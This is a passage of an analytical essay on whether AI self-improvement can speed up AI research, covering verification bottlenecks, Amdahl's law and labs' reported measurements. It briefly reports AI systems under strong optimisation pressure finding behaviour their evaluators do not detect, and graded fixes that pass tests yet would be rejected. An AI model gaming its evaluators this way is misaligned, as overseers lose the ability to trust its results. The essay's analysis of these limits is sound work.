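| 1.5, growing by 10% a step | 6.0, 5.3, 4.6, 4.1, 3.6 | 23.6 |
| 1.5, growing by 25% a step | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.5, growing by 50% a step | 6.0, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4, 12.4 | 44.6 |

With growth of 25% a step, progress stops accelerating, and five steps take more than twice as long as they would with no handicap.

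Forecasters usually describe the underlying acceleration with *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. In the simplest model, where each step is one doubling of efficiency, *q* = 2^(1/r − 1). An *r* of 1.5 gives a *q* of about 0.8, and steps stop getting shorter when *r* falls to 1. Nobody knows *r* precisely. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, accounting for the computing power that experiments need cuts the estimate of *r* to about a third of its previous value, which is below 1. In that case, there would be no acceleration for a data shortage to cancel. Forethought also thinks fixed computing power could plausibly block the explosion, but treats this as a separate problem from data.

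Whether *c* is greater than 1 depends on how the work needed for checking changes. Forethought expects hard problems to remain easier to set and verify than to solve. When a model succeeds at a task that people could set and check but not do, the result is above the human-data ceiling. Formal mathematics fits this expectation well. The work Lean does to check a proof depends on the proof's length, not on how hard it was to find, and even the long Riemann proof took only a day to check.

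For other kinds of work, checking may well get more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task and the cost for a person to verify the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verification rises when feedback takes longer to arrive and when the experts who can judge the work become scarcer and better paid. As a result, some tasks can be checked, but checking them isn't worth paying for.

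Falling success rates would have the same effect even if each check always took the same resources. If half as many attempts succeed on a harder set of problems, the developer has to check twice as many attempts for each correct answer, unless someone supplies problems of intermediate difficulty.

The handicap could also shrink, because better models make better checkers. Forethought describes another way it might disappear. If data become gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling, that difficulty is already slowing progress and is part of the trend that forecasters extend. Past the ceiling there would be no further slowing of this kind, and progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests. Forethought thinks this is less likely, because extracting skill from people is quite different from creating it from nothing. It also points out that data in many fields are already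 close to the ceiling, so if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

The handicap probably stays about the same in formal mathematics and grows wherever checking an answer requires an expert or a long experiment. AI research includes both kinds of problem. A program can immediately measure whether a change makes a small model train faster, but finding out whether it also helps a very large model may take a very large training run.

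A slowdown caused by expensive checking might also be hard to see. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that companies under pressure to automate will deploy work without checking it. Releases would then continue at full speed, and the faults or false gains that checking would have caught would emerge later.

### Measuring a system that is better than its judges

Genewein and colleagues call the lack of good enough checks the "Evaluation Problem". A developer who wants to improve general intelligence needs a score that detects small improvements, covers many abilities and still works when the system is better than any person. No such score exists. Systems soon reach the top scores on fixed benchmarks, and comparing a superhuman answer with a human one cannot show whether it is right. Systems under strong pressure to improve also tend to find behavior that their evaluator does not detect.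 Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might therefore stall or go wrong fairly quickly.

They see two ways to produce scores fast enough. One is to generate tests automatically, such as by having systems compete in zero-sum games or having one system set problems for another. This worked in Go, but a finite set of such tests may not measure general ability. The other is to use an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress, that a system could hardly achieve without general intelligence, but the scores would then be rare and noisy.

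More computing power alone doesn't solve this. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, so a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. It could also run 18 times as many AI judges, but if one copy misses a certain kind of mistake, the others probably will too.

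A complete solution would require something like the Gödel machine, an old proposal. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes it as a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Modern successors replace the proof with experiments or learned estimates, which are practical but can be wrong. Even the original machine needs someone to define "beneficial" in advance. *Beyond Fixed Representations* finds that current research systems work best where people have already settled what to measure and what counts as success.

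*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also distinguishes deciding what counts as better from deciding what to work on, and finds that researchers measure the first far better than the second. It concludes that people are still the last check on open-ended research and will be for some time.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts the self-improvement loops that researchers have built in each field and rates the difficulty of verification there on a five-step scale. The correlation is −0.75, so fields where checking is harder tend to have fewer loops. This is good evidence about where people choose to build loops, but not about how far the loops go. Fields where checking is easy also attract researchers because they are convenient, and models may have been strong in those fields to begin with.

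### How much the slow part matters

Suppose 80% of the work in a research project is checkable and AI makes that part 20 times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 20 hours for the uncheckable work and 80/20 = 4 hours for the rest. The total is 24 hours, so the whole project is about 4.2 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *k* is how many times faster it gets, then

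overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

However large *k* becomes, the 20 hours remain, so the project can never be more than five times faster.

| Checkable share of the work | Overall speed-up if that share is 20 times faster | If it is 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 19.6 | 20 |

If 80% of the work is checkable, making that work another 50 times faster adds less than one to the overall speedup factor, while raising the checkable share to 95% more than doubles it.

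The same reasoning appears in a debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Lambert criticises. A reader replying to his essay explains that the scenario assumes AI research speeds up roughly fivefold when AI takes over all the coding, though the reader expects about threefold. To reach a 25-fold speed-up, AI has to match the best researchers at everything, including the messy work of studying data. By the formula, AI would have to speed up at least 96% of the work.

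The slow part can also grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. If the extra output doubled the uncheckable work in the example from 20 hours to 40, the project would take 44 hours and the speedup would fall to 2.3 times.

Amdahl's law underestimates the possible speedup when fast work can replace slow work. Suppose the 20 uncheckable hours go into choosing which experiments to run. If experiments run quickly, the team can choose less carefully and run more of them. If it spends 5 hours choosing and runs twice as many, the project takes 5 + 160/20 = 13 hours. That is 7.7 times faster, which exceeds the law's limit of five. The uncheckable share can also shrink, since a skill that has no check today may get one, or may improve through practice on other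 tasks.

Running twice as many experiments takes twice as much computing, and a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without much more computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Forethought's later essay makes a rough estimate for the point when AI alone can do as much AI research as people alone, assuming that combining the two multiplies the available thinking by ten and that software progress comes half from thinking and half from computing. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of 10^0.5, or about three, and AI progress as a whole by about two. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula sets no upper limit on the speed-up, but each further tenfold increase in thinking would only about triple the speed of software progress.

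### What AI companies measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Almost all such figures come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers tasks that range from fully checkable to barely checkable. At the checkable end, each new Claude model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

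In another experiment, Claude agents had to work out how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed the experiments. The score measured how much of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, the kind of failure that a check on small models would miss.

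Evidence about judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the person had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though it also depends on an AI judge.

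In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic argues that progress will speed up even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, because people can spend nearly all their time choosing them. Under Amdahl's law, this speedup is possible but limited.

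In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

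Anthropic estimated these shares from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did it instantly, the research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Claude's collaboration on the rest would increase that speedup by an unknown amount. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is compatible with a rapid rise in the index.

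OpenAI's figures give a similar picture. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help along the way. The writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also judged in 2026 that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

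Claims like these take a lot of work to check properly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a system that beats its rival by using far more computing has not necessarily found a better method. It cites a study in which web-browsing agents with extra skill and memory modules rarely beat a plain agent with the same computing budget. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its index.

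### Learning from the real world

Forethought and its critics agree that training a model on code and mathematics does not make it a good lawyer or plant manager. They disagree about whether such training could produce a better learning method, which the developer could then use to train models for those jobs quickly.

Forethought's argument starts from the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both. Developers could look for algorithms that learn coding and mathematics from few examples, test how quickly they learn unfamiliar software or a video game, and keep the best. If this works, the problem of learning from the real world becomes partly checkable, because a computer can score an algorithm by how many examples it needs.

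Reed doubts that anyone could choose between two such algorithms without a varied set of real problems to test them on. He cites a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the SWE-bench fixes that passed automatic grading. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability, after people have failed to for most of a century. Patel's argument is not decisive, since AlphaZero's programmers could not play Go at its level either. But they could use the rules of Go to check whether their algorithm worked.

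Even a very efficient algorithm would need some real examples. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job. Reed told Transformer that recordings of every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC would take months to collect, that the first attempt at using them would fail, and such delays could add several years. Companies may also refuse to share data that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer deals that protect this advantage, such as a model that only the company that supplied the training data can use. It guesses that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

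A more basic difficulty, raised in a comment on Forethought's essay, is that researchers must learn to judge which research to pursue from few examples, because the field keeps changing. If so, efficient learning has to come before the software intelligence explosion rather than result from it. Forethought has a partial answer. It expects that when AI first matches human researchers, people will still do the parts of research with little data, and it thinks AI without their help could get by with constant testing and much more computing. That would replace judgement with checking, which works only while each check needs few resources.
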